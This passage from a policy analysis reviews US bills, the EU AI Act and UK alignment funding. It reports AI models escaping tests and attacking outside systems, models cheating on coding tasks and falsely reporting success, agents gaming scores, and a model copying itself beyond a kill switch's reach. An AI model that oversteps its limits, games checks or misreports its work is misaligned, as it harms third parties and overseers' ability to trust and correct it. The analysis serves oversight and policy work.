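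Even so, the accord has a better chance of catching misalignment than the June order does. A team that monitors a model's behaviour might have noticed Anthropic's January intrusion in less than seven months. That depends on what the team reads and whether anyone outside the company hears of its findings. The White House was considering making the commitments binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. For now, the accord sets no penalty for companies that miss a deadline.

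### Assessors inside the companies

An auditor who visits an AI company once a year sees what the company has prepared. Adam Schiff, a Democratic senator from California, prefers monitors who work inside the company. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) calls truly independent monitors one of the most promising suggestions and wants a law requiring them at every company.

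Two companies have started giving outside evaluators inside access without a law requiring it. In October, Anthropic gave six METR staff access much like its own employees' and compared them to the examiners who work full-time inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions, according to *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays in publication.

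Placing assessors inside AI companies is probably the measure best suited to finding misalignment. They can read records of what models did during ordinary work, which looks less like a test. They can also see models that the company uses internally but has not released, and they can do all this without delaying a release.

Under voluntary testing arrangements, the company still controls what information gets out, as Anthropic's redactions to METR's November assessment showed. The company can also end the arrangement, and competitors with the most to hide are the least likely to enter one.

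### Three bills in Congress

Three bills would give the government explicit power over frontier models. Representatives Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, are drafting the SAFE AI Act. Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat, has introduced the MONITOR Act. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, has revised the FRONTIER Act, which she first introduced in July with Jay Obernolte, a Republican. Obernolte has not formally joined the new version, so the SAFE AI Act is the only bipartisan bill of the three.

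*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department and a system of evaluations.

| | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act | Revised FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | Government evaluators inside the companies | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations |
| Who can block a model | The Commerce Secretary | The federal government, by refusing approval | The federal government |
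| What is binding | Federal safety standards, and liability for models' unintended actions against third parties | Approval before release | Evaluations, but no binding federal safety standards |

Under SAFE, the Commerce Secretary would almost immediately gain emergency powers to halt a model, while most of the other measures would start after 18 months. Hashim and colleagues give a timetable only for SAFE.

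When a model is tested matters as much as who tests it. The models that broke into outside systems in 2026 did so during the companies' own tests, so a licence required only at release would have come too late or not at all. SAFE requires tests both before a company uses a model internally and before it sells it. This would still not cover the first rounds of testing, but it would require a model to be tested before the company used it for its own research.

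SAFE's liability rule also addresses misalignment more directly than anything in the executive order. If a model attacks a bystander without its developer intending it to, the developer pays. The rule would cover cases like Mythos 5's intrusion into the security vendor's database, and it would give developers a reason to look for such behaviour even where the regulator misses it. It would have less effect on the worst cases, because no company could pay for a global catastrophe.

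The choice between government and private testers is partly about speed. Independent verification organisations are private bodies that would check developers under federal supervision, but most of them do not exist yet. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that government testers could be faster and more independent, since they would have only about five frontier developers to cover. The paper analyses a plan for mandatory tests by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small testing office in the Commerce Department. Under that plan, developers could release a model if CAISI missed its deadline, so the strength of the requirement would depend on the office's staff and tools.

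Funding is therefore part of the design. An earlier 269-page draft, the Great American AI Act, would have authorised $100 million a year for CAISI, according to LawAI, a legal research group. *Congress moves at tech pace* recounts that the July version of FRONTIER took over the draft's central provisions seven weeks after the draft appeared. The July version covered models whose training, including later substantial changes to the model, took more than 10²⁶ operations, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). Operations are easy to count, but they measure how much computing went into a model, not how the model behaves.

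None of the three bills would override stronger state laws. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) calls SAFE "a floor – not a ceiling". California's SB 53, which *Trust but Verify* (Carnegie Endowment, 2026) examines, already requires transparency and incident reports from frontier developers and would stay in force. As recently as September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would have overridden state AI laws, along with creating a duty of care for developers and a power to block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

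Any of these laws would probably face a court challenge. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) argues that the First Amendment likely protects a model's algorithms as speech but not its weights, the learned numbers that determine what it does. It classes limits on releasing a model openly, or on selling access to it, as prior restraints, which ban speech before it occurs and which American courts rarely allow. It also concludes that a system of approvals needs a new act of Congress, which creates a difficulty for the present arrangement.

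### A limit on how fast models improve

SAFE is the first bill to deal directly with recursive self-improvement. The bill would let CAISI require a company to set and keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on development inputs such as compute. CAISI could also require "meaningful human oversight" at specified levels. Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect forbid fully automated AI research.

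A limit on inputs would be much easier to enforce than one on capabilities. Even with staff inside Anthropic, METR could give only a wide range for the speed-up, and a company near a legal limit would have an incentive to argue for the low end. Inspectors can count chips and the hours they run. But better algorithms let a company get more out of the same chips, so regulators would have to tighten the limit over time.

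Human oversight is also hard to define. An engineer who approves a thousand AI-written changes a day is not really overseeing them. The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, a bill described by the Office of Rep. Whitesides, would help by directing CAISI to test whether models can do AI research on their own and letting federal evaluators ask developers how much work they complete without human review. The bill doesn't limit unreviewed work, but a regulator would need those figures to set a limit.

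The 18-month delay may be the bill's biggest problem, although a new regulator needs time to hire staff and write standards. At the pace METR estimates for Anthropic, those 18 months would bring as much progress as three years used to. The whole race in Gan's model also lasts 18 months. Gan assumed that figure, but delaying the law until the race might be over is risky.

SAFE has not yet passed. The present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it has not passed lapses, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce it. If SAFE passed early in 2027, its growth limits could begin in mid-2028. Until then, the government would depend on the emergency power, which is useful only if someone notices the danger in time.

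### Anthropic's draft and the shutdown bill

In October the news outlet Politico published a bill that Anthropic had been circulating privately in Congress. It would let the government block a model that could kill or injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, according to The Brussels Times' *Anthropic to put forward AI safety law* (2026). The harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The draft therefore explicitly covers misalignment, which the June order does not mention.

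Under the draft bill, the government could block a model only by showing a court that catastrophe was imminent, and outside evaluators would need no licence (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). None of the 2026 break-ins came close to the draft's thresholds. They were warnings about later models, and the draft gives a government little power to act on such warnings. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argues that the draft might make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is today.

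A court hearing protects companies from a president who wants to punish them, and Conner also asks for judicial review of any restriction. Congress could provide these safeguards by letting the government stop a model for a short period and requiring a court to review the order afterwards. Anthropic has promised to change another part of the draft, which would override some state laws, and called its wording "not precise enough".

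Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in July. The bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to slow down, suspend or shut down those systems, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026). The Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown if it judged a system capable of catastrophic harm. Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems* reports that the sponsors cited an attack by OpenAI models on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

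A working off switch is cheap and does not delay a release. But it does not help detect misalignment, and the failure in Anthropic's cases was in detection. A switch at the developer's data centre also could not shut down a copy running elsewhere, whether a thief stole it or the model copied itself there.

At the other extreme, the Artificial Superintelligence Ban Act would ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency's rules took effect. American developers would have to stop this work while Chinese developers continued, unless China agreed to stop too.

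### Whether companies may agree to slow down

If Congress does not slow developers down, they could try to slow down together. But Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and an agreement to delay better products looks like one.

On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement when they publicly supported slowing down AI development (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). The allegation may be difficult to prove. The Supreme Court held in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) that parallel behaviour alone is not enough to allege a conspiracy, and METR found that Anthropic was speeding up during the weeks in question.

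An actual agreement among developers to slow down would be more exposed to antitrust challenge. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the claim that competition itself was the danger. Developers who defended a slowdown by arguing that racing is unsafe would be making much the same argument. They would have a stronger defense if they only shared test methods or incident reports, because courts usually weigh the benefits of such cooperation against any harm to competition.

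Amodei has asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said safety work does not need to wait for one. Most of the antitrust experts the US Chamber of Commerce consulted for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

Regulators can issue guidance without Congress, describe exactly what companies may do, and still act if companies use a safety agreement to keep prices up or newcomers out. An exemption is harder to withdraw once companies depend on it. Congress has considered limited relief. American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* reports that the draft act covered the sharing of data on cyber threats.

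But guidance does not bind private plaintiffs. Even if the Justice Department tells companies that it does not intend to challenge a plan, customers can still sue, as the chatbot subscribers did. That risk is tolerable for companies exchanging incident reports, but probably too great for a joint pause or for the shared capability limits that OpenAI proposed in November. A law that orders each company to slow down avoids the problem because the companies need no agreement with each other. SAFE's growth limits could serve this purpose.

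Slowing American companies together would also ease one source of pressure to race, because they would no longer have to fear falling behind each other, though they could still fall behind Chinese developers.

### What the measures cost the American lead

Stratfor, a geopolitical intelligence firm, warns that the limits on release and export could slow American innovation and help Chinese companies, including in foreign sales. The argument about sales is stronger than the one about innovation. A foreign customer who lost access to Fable overnight in June has reason to want a supplier that Washington cannot cut off, and may not return even if the American model is better.

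The effect on capability is smaller. OpenAI waited 12 days after its limited release of GPT-5.6 before it reportedly received permission for a broad one. In Gan's main example, the lead is six months. The full 30-day window would equal a sixth of that lead, and the 90 days in the May draft would equal half. These fractions overstate the loss, because the developer can keep training its next model while the government examines the last one. The developer does lose revenue and feedback from users during the wait.

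Delaying a model's release for review may also slow the rival. Some developers use distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, and this is much harder while only approved partners have access to the stronger model. The delay only postpones distillation, so a month of review protects at most about a month of lead.

Most of the other measures would cause little delay, because the accord, the embedded assessors and the shutdown bill do not require companies to get approval before offering a model to customers. MONITOR could be slower than the present system if there are too few verification organisations to handle every model, and a delay caused by a shortage of testers is harder to justify than one caused by a danger someone has found.

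Opponents have their best case against SAFE. Tests before internal use would temporarily keep a developer's newest model out of its own research, and METR credits AI with most of Anthropic's recent speed-up. Gan's rule that made the leader do its research with an older model had a similar effect and raised global risk because the follower kept racing. That rule delayed the leader's models by months. A test lasting days would do far less harm, so the harm would depend heavily on how quickly CAISI tests models.

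Growth limits could work better if CAISI applied them to inputs from the start. In Gan's model, spreading the delay evenly lowered global risk, but the leader also spent heavily on safety throughout. SAFE's wording seems broad enough to allow a cap on the compute used to build stronger AI, but apparently not to require the safety spending. The lower risk also depends on Gan's assumption that the winner takes all.

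The clause permits CAISI to set limits but does not require it to. A president could therefore hold the power in reserve and offer to use it if China accepted matching limits. Because of the 18-month delay, the United States could not carry out that offer before mid-2028.

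## The European Union's AI Act and models built abroad

The European Union has few frontier developers, and the Council of the EU, which represents the member governments, acknowledges that frontier capabilities come mainly from outside the bloc. But foreign developers want to sell in the EU, and the AI Act imposes binding safety duties on those that sell there. European legislators could accept some delay more easily than American ones because they had no lead to protect.

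### Which companies and models the Act covers

The Act's rules for general-purpose models apply to any company that places such a model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company does this when it first makes the model available in the EU, whether as a download, through a cloud service or inside another product. Companies based outside the EU must also appoint a representative there.

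The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", roughly a risk of large-scale harm. The Act presumes that a model carries this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP (arithmetic operations), a tenth of the threshold in the July version of the American FRONTIER Act. The developer of a model above the threshold can argue that it is not among the most advanced, and the Commission, the EU's executive, can classify a model below the threshold as a systemic risk. The French consultancy inno³ counts about a dozen suppliers worldwide with models above the threshold, including China's DeepSeek.

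The Act's computing threshold is becoming outdated. Before enforcement began, the regulatory news service MLex reported that the threshold reflected the technology of two and a half years earlier and that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update it. As computing gets cheaper, a fixed threshold covers more companies, including European ones, that are well behind the leaders.

### What the Code of Practice asks for

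Developers of systemic-risk models must evaluate them, assess and reduce the risks, protect the models against theft and misuse, and report serious incidents. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice turns these duties into procedures. Independent experts drafted it and the Commission published it in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but a company that does not follow the Code must show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

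Under the safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), each company writes a framework that divides risk into tiers and describes the safeguards each tier needs. The company also estimates when its models will exceed the highest tier they have reached so far. It runs light tests at chosen points during development and a full assessment before release. If it finds the risk unacceptable, it adds safeguards and assesses the model again.

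The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists loss of control among the risks that developers must address. The Code also tells companies to review their frameworks when a model's "propensities" change, meaning what it tends to do and not just what it can do. This makes the Code much more relevant to misalignment than the American order of June 2026, whose tests cover only cyber skill. The Code treats the ability to automate AI research as another source of systemic risk. Companies must tell the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, how they plan to develop a model further over the next six months, including with the help of other AI.

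| Step | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Notify the Commission that a model meets the compute threshold | Two weeks after the developer knows it does or will |
| Confirm the safety framework | Four weeks after that notice, and at least two weeks before release |
| Give the AI Office the unredacted framework | Five business days after confirming it |
| Make a first report of a serious incident | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity |
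| Update the report | Every four weeks until the company resolves the incident |
| Make a final report | 60 days after the company resolves the incident |

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) lists the reporting deadlines. They are short, but a company can only report an incident it has noticed. Each company also sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, but must justify them to the AI Office.

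The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies as full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and France's Mistral. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign and said the Code restricts innovation, according to Newswav's *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code*. No leading Chinese developer is on the list.

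Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories can expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. A signature is weak evidence of good practice, though. Anthropic had signed by August 2025 and still missed its model's intrusion the following January. At that point the Commission could not yet fine anyone, and it had promised to treat signatories that fell short in the first year as acting in good faith.

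### Enforcement since August 2026

On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to demand documents, obtain access to models for evaluation and require companies to reduce risks. Access can extend to a model's source code (Lawfare, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*). The Commission can fine a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026).

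Lawyers disagree about whether the AI Office can keep a model out of Europe. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told MLex (2026) that it cannot, and that fines are the most it can impose. But Article 93 of the Act lets the Commission request that a company restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and Article 101 lets it fine a company that refuses. The *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) on artificialintelligenceact.eu also lists recalls among the enforcement actions. The Commission therefore cannot take a model off the market itself, but it can fine a company that keeps selling one it considers dangerous.

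Compulsory access is an improvement on voluntary access. The EU asked for access to Anthropic's Mythos model for months before the company agreed in June, according to The Next Web. Staffing may limit the AI Office more than its legal powers do. Agence Europe reported before the new powers took effect that only 40 of the office's 140 staff worked on AI safety.

The first test of these powers concerns the break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. The Commission was talking to both companies by 31 July. According to a Euronews report cited by Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, the companies handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests for information. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said the Office's first requests to developers covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor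 the use of their models. On 9 October the Act's Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts, held a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents and recursive self-improvement.

On 4 December Bloomberg reported that formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic could open that month or be delayed until January. By 6 December the Commission had not announced either one. A spokesperson said the Commission had only sent requests and was still assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

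### Whether the Act covers models still in testing

Article 2(8) of the AI Act exempts research, testing and development on a model before its developer places it on the market or puts it into service. The OpenAI models that escaped were still unreleased at the time. If the exemption covers the 2026 break-ins, the EU's main law on loss of control does not apply to the best-documented cases of models breaking out of their tests.

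The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and the models did attack real systems. However, the Act defines such testing as testing done outside a laboratory or simulation to gather data on a system in its intended use. OpenAI and Anthropic meant to keep their models isolated, so a court would have to stretch the definition to include an unplanned escape.

The European Commission told MLex that internal use of a model, including the testing at OpenAI and Anthropic, might count as placing it on the market, and that it would decide case by case. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green who helped negotiate the Act in the European Parliament, replied that this does not give companies enough legal certainty.

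*Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), from the evaluator Apollo Research, is the most detailed analysis of this route. Recital 97, one of the explanatory passages before the Act's articles, treats a model as placed on the market once its developer builds it into a system and puts that system into service. Putting into service includes supplying a system for the developer's own use in the EU. An AI company that gives an unreleased model to its engineers in Paris could therefore fall under the Act. The Act is harder to apply when the engineers are in California, unless colleagues in the EU use the model's output.

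A separate exemption, in Article 2(6), covers models that a developer builds and uses solely for scientific research. Pistillo interprets it narrowly, by analogy with EU chemicals law, which defines scientific research as work under controlled conditions with less than a tonne of a substance a year. On this interpretation, a model that helps a company develop its next product would not qualify. But Pistillo also concludes that testing before a model's first internal use is probably exempt under Article 2(8). The argument that the Act applies is therefore stronger for a model already doing a company's research than for one in its first tests.

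The Commission's best argument may be about risk management, because that argument does not depend on counting a test as a sale. The Act requires developers of systemic-risk models to assess risks that arise from development as well as from sale and use. Once a company sells a model in the EU, the Commission can ask how it handled those risks while building it. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Developers must also notify the Commission as soon as they know a model will pass the compute threshold, which suggests that legislators did not mean to exempt everything before release. But this argument would not cover a model that its developer never offers in Europe, and it would let the Commission act only after a dangerous test is over.

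Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute says the Act cannot leave a "regulatory black hole" when an experimental agent starts operating in the real world. If the courts interpret the exemption broadly, that is a good reason to amend the Act. Legislators could copy wording from California's SB 53, which already requires large frontier developers to manage catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) warns that academics who publish models alongside their papers may already face duties they lack the resources to meet, so legislators should limit any change to systemic-risk models.

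### Whether the Act changes training in California or Hangzhou

A company can limit its labels on AI-generated images to Europe, but training a separate European version of a frontier model would be very expensive. If the Act leads a developer to change its training or isolate its tests better, users everywhere benefit. The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls this spread of EU standards the Brussels effect, but it is not automatic. When the EU's data protection law took effect in 2018, Microsoft extended the main rights to customers worldwide, while Facebook switched about 1.5 billion users outside Europe to American terms so that the law would not cover them.

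For AI, the evidence of a single global standard consists mostly of written rules and commitments. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggested that the Code's safety chapter may indicate what will be expected of frontier developers worldwide, and most of the leading American companies have signed it. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Google already had safety frameworks, and California now imposes similar duties. It is hard to identify a model that a company trained differently because of the Act.

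Companies sometimes hold products back from Europe. Google opened its Bard chatbot to 180 countries in May 2023 but left out the EU until July. In July 2024 Meta said it would withhold from the EU its next Llama models that could process images as well as text. Both cases came before the Act's duties for general-purpose models began, and data protection was the main issue. They are evidence that European regulation can delay access for Europeans, but they provide little evidence about the AI Act's own drawbacks. A late European launch does not slow a developer's training, so it does not make the model safer or do much to shrink the American lead. The Act requires no approval before release, unlike the bills in Congress that would let the government block a model.

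The Act is harder to enforce against developers in Hangzhou, where DeepSeek and Alibaba are based. It applies in full to systemic-risk models even when anyone can download their weights. But Cerqueira Da Costa (2026), in *Free, Open, and Untouchable?*, argues that regulators cannot verify what developers of these models declare, and that developers outside the EU face no meaningful consequences for ignoring the Act. A recall also cannot remove copies that people have already downloaded. The Commission would have more leverage over Alibaba, which sells cloud services in Europe, than over a company with few European customers or assets.

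The Act applies equally to American and Chinese companies but puts more pressure on the Americans, who earn more in Europe. That gives Washington a reason to resist it. Trump threatened the EU with "substantial" tariffs after it fined Google $1 billion in July under a different law, The Next Web reported. The June restrictions on Anthropic's models also showed that the US government can cut off Europe's access to American AI. The Commission may hesitate to use its full powers because it risks both tariffs and the loss of that access.

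Critics who want the Act relaxed argue that it burdens Europe's own developers, who are already struggling to catch up, and cannot control training elsewhere. They had some success in 2026, when the European Parliament and Council amended the Act, partly to reduce the cost of compliance, but the general-purpose rules still became enforceable on schedule. The criticism is a good argument for raising the compute threshold, which would exempt smaller developers but still cover the leading ones. It is a much weaker argument for dropping the duties on the most advanced models, because their failures can harm Europe wherever they are built. Around the start of September, another incident involving OpenAI's models came to light, this time with a German website as the target.

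## Public money for alignment research: the UK AI Security Institute

The AI Act gives regulators little power over a developer with few customers or assets in Europe, but such a developer can still use published alignment research. A government can fund this research without a treaty and without delaying its own companies. Funding it probably depends less on what a rival does than any other measure a government could take.

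The benefit of publicly funded alignment research still depends partly on what the rival does. A Chinese developer in a hurry can ignore a British safety method, especially one that makes its model slower or more expensive to run. It is also far from certain that the research will produce methods that work.

### The institute and its grants

The UK AI Security Institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). It has recruited over 100 technical staff, some from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and has priority access to leading models, according to the institute's *The Alignment Project*. It tests the most powerful models before their release (Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*), and DSIT's annual report for 2025–26 states that it had tested more than 30 models. In October 2026 the government promised the institute an additional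 £120 million ($161 million). HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) describes this as money for testing and technical standards as well as research, so alignment will get only part of it.

The Alignment Project, the institute's fund for outside researchers, started in 2025 with £15 million, according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*. It passed £27 million in February 2026, after OpenAI gave about £5.6 million and Microsoft also contributed (Capacity's *OpenAI and Microsoft boost UK AI Alignment Project* (2026)). Other funders include Canadian and Australian government bodies, Amazon, Anthropic and several philanthropies, so the money is only partly public, and some of it comes from companies whose models the institute tests.

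The first round paid for over 60 projects in eight countries, with grants of £50,000 to £1 million. Each project has to address one of two questions in the AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas*: how to stop an AI system from doing something dangerous even if it tries to, or how to design one that does not try to do so. The researchers come from mathematics, economics and cognitive science as well as computer science.

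These sums are small by the industry's standards. OpenAI and Anthropic have promised a new British biosecurity laboratory up to £200 million in credits for using their models, seven times the Alignment Project's first round, although credits cost a company less than their face value. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and training in 2024. The first round is less than 1% of that. Neither figure measures what companies spend on alignment, which they rarely report separately.

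The institute's first Frontier AI Trends Report drew on two years of tests. No model in them showed harmful spontaneous behaviour, although controlled experiments found early signs of skills linked to autonomy, Greenberg reported for the technology site Digit. In 2026, however, Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions in one of the institute's tests. Good behaviour by one generation of models is weak evidence about the next, so the institute has to keep testing.

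Less dramatic misbehaviour is already common. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the institute, cites developers' own tests with coding tasks that can't be solved honestly. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples.

### Whether money is the bottleneck

*UK AI Safety Institute Awards £27M to 60 Alignment Research Teams* (Griffin, 2026) reports that more than 800 teams applied to the Alignment Project and about one in thirteen got a grant. The fund had plenty of applicants, though many of the rejected proposals may have been weak. The institute had expected to open a second round in summer 2026. It now says it is unlikely to run a similar programme this year, though it plans other academic grants.

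Testing models also takes money. In July the institute warned that low-budget tests can understate a model's hacking ability, because the result depends on how much computing the testers pay for (MLex, *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns*, 2026).

Lack of time may limit alignment research more than lack of money. On 29 November the institute's directors wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, that AI capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", though they called this highly uncertain. Burnham read the passage to a parliamentary committee the next day (transcript in Byrne, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, 2026). A new grant can take years to produce a trained researcher. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* that human researchers are too slow and too few for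 the amount of work superintelligence may require, and that AI will probably have to do much of it.

If that works, a government could buy alignment research much as it buys computing. In an August 2026 experiment, an AI researcher cost about $4 an hour to run, while the human researchers received $150 an hour.

### Failures that a test can measure

That experiment is the best evidence so far that AI can do some of this work. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner chose ten failures with public tests, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users against the truth) and reward hacking (exploiting a flaw in how a task is scored). For each failure, five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel on a small open model. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one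 chip, got a score and tried again, for up to 48 hours. The agents never saw the test questions. Chen and colleagues also kept one test secret from the agents to check whether improvements carried over.

The best methods reduced all ten failures, including on the hidden test, and still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers had up to eight hours each to propose methods for seven of the failures. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap to a perfect score, compared with 20% for the humans, according to Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*.

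The comparison favours the agents because they could revise their methods after each score, while the humans could not change their ideas after submitting them. The agents' result is also the best of roughly 150 attempts, so luck inflates it, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The treated models scored lower at following instructions in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them, and the check on general ability was too coarse to reject a drop of that size.

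A frontier developer would need today's model to align a stronger successor, and a smaller trial came closer to testing this. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours choosing training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. The resulting model scored 65% on an automated audit of its behaviour, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8, which had undergone Anthropic's full alignment training.

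### Failures that nobody can measure yet

In all these trials the agents had a score to improve. Much alignment research has no such score, and researchers have to judge which questions are worth months of work. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can make that judgement. Experienced researchers rated AI-written research proposals, discussed their disagreements with another rater, and rated the proposals again. The test used 92 pairs of proposals whose scores were well apart and whose raters were confident. The best model, Claude Fable 5, picked the same proposal as the experts in 60% of pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for another human researcher.

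Guessing would score 50%, and the margin of error is about ten points either way, so even the best model may have had no judgement of this kind. The test may be too harsh, though. One reader of *TASTE* calculated that the humans spent only about ten minutes on each proposal and noted that the model used little computing power, so both might do better with more effort. Even a higher score would show only that the model agrees with experts, who can share the same mistakes.

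Bowkis and colleagues explain why success on the ten failures may not extend to the ones that matter most. To make a model more capable, a developer trains it, measures it and adjusts. Alignment researchers most need to know what a powerful model does when it has the chance to cause serious harm, but nobody can safely run that test. They use substitutes, such as honesty tests and staged temptations, and have to judge how well the results predict behavior in the real situation. If a model's score improves, it may have become more honest, or it may have lost only the kinds of dishonesty the test detects. Anthropic ran many such tests on Mythos 5 before release and still did not expect the recklessness it later found.

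Using AI systems as researchers could make these mistakes harder to catch. Developers train them partly on human approval, which removes the errors that people notice and leaves the ones they miss. Their errors are also likely to be similar, because copies of one model share the same training. Suppose five safety tests each have a 10% chance of passing a dangerous model. The chance that all five pass it is 1 in 100,000 if the tests are independent, but could be close to 10% if they all rest on the same mistaken assumption. A government that wrongly treated the tests as independent would be far too confident that the model was safe.

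Cheating is a smaller problem for now. Chen and colleagues caught it in 2.4% of attempts, and in most of these the agent re-ran a method in the hope of a lucky score. But the researchers point out that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes three research runs at Arcadia Impact. It reports that models often misunderstood the spirit of a task while chasing its score, and that people who read the logs often got a wrong impression of what had happened.

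This is a reason for public funders to leave the measurable failures mostly to companies, which have customers who complain about them and can now work on them cheaply. Public money would add more if it funded ways to measure the failures that have no test yet. The AI Security Institute already lists this among its research areas, in *Benchmark Design and Evaluation*.

### What rivals can safely share

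In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon. The Americans gained from preventing an accidental Soviet detonation, which could have started a war, and the devices did not make Soviet weapons more powerful. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) looks for work on AI with the same properties. It examines whether cooperation in four areas would advance AI in general, help the rival catch up, expose secrets or give someone an opening for sabotage.

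Verification research develops ways to check claims about AI systems, such as how much compute a developer used to train one. Confirming that figure does not improve the model. However, inspectors in a data centre might learn about its hardware and security, and a rival that helped design the checking tool could hide a flaw in it and later use that flaw to fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such tools in the open and paying people to find flaws.

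Shared protocols, such as a common definition of an AI incident, carry even less risk, because they mostly contain what both sides already know. The danger is political, since governments and companies have used international standards to favour their own industries and could do so here.

Software for running tests, such as the institute's Inspect, is fairly safe to share because it reveals little and is already public. A joint computing cluster is riskier, since chips bought for safety experiments can also train stronger models.

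How safely rivals can work together on evaluations depends on what they are testing. They can develop tests for false or biased answers without revealing secrets, but a test of hacking skill may require knowledge that neither wants to give away. Testers also look for ways to get the best performance out of a model, and these methods can improve it in ordinary use. For example, telling a model to "think step by step" raised scores on many tasks, and developers later built the instruction into some products.

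Bucknall and colleagues conclude that verification and protocols are the areas best suited to cooperation between rivals. Their four areas leave out training methods, which act on misalignment most directly. The August experiment gives some reason to think rivals could share these too. Several of the models in it came from Chinese developers, including Alibaba's Qwen, so a Chinese company could try the methods immediately. The methods also made models slightly worse at following instructions, so sharing them would do little to help a rival catch up. Sharing the system of agents that found the methods would be riskier, because a developer could set it to raise capability scores instead.

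### Whether safety research speeds up the race

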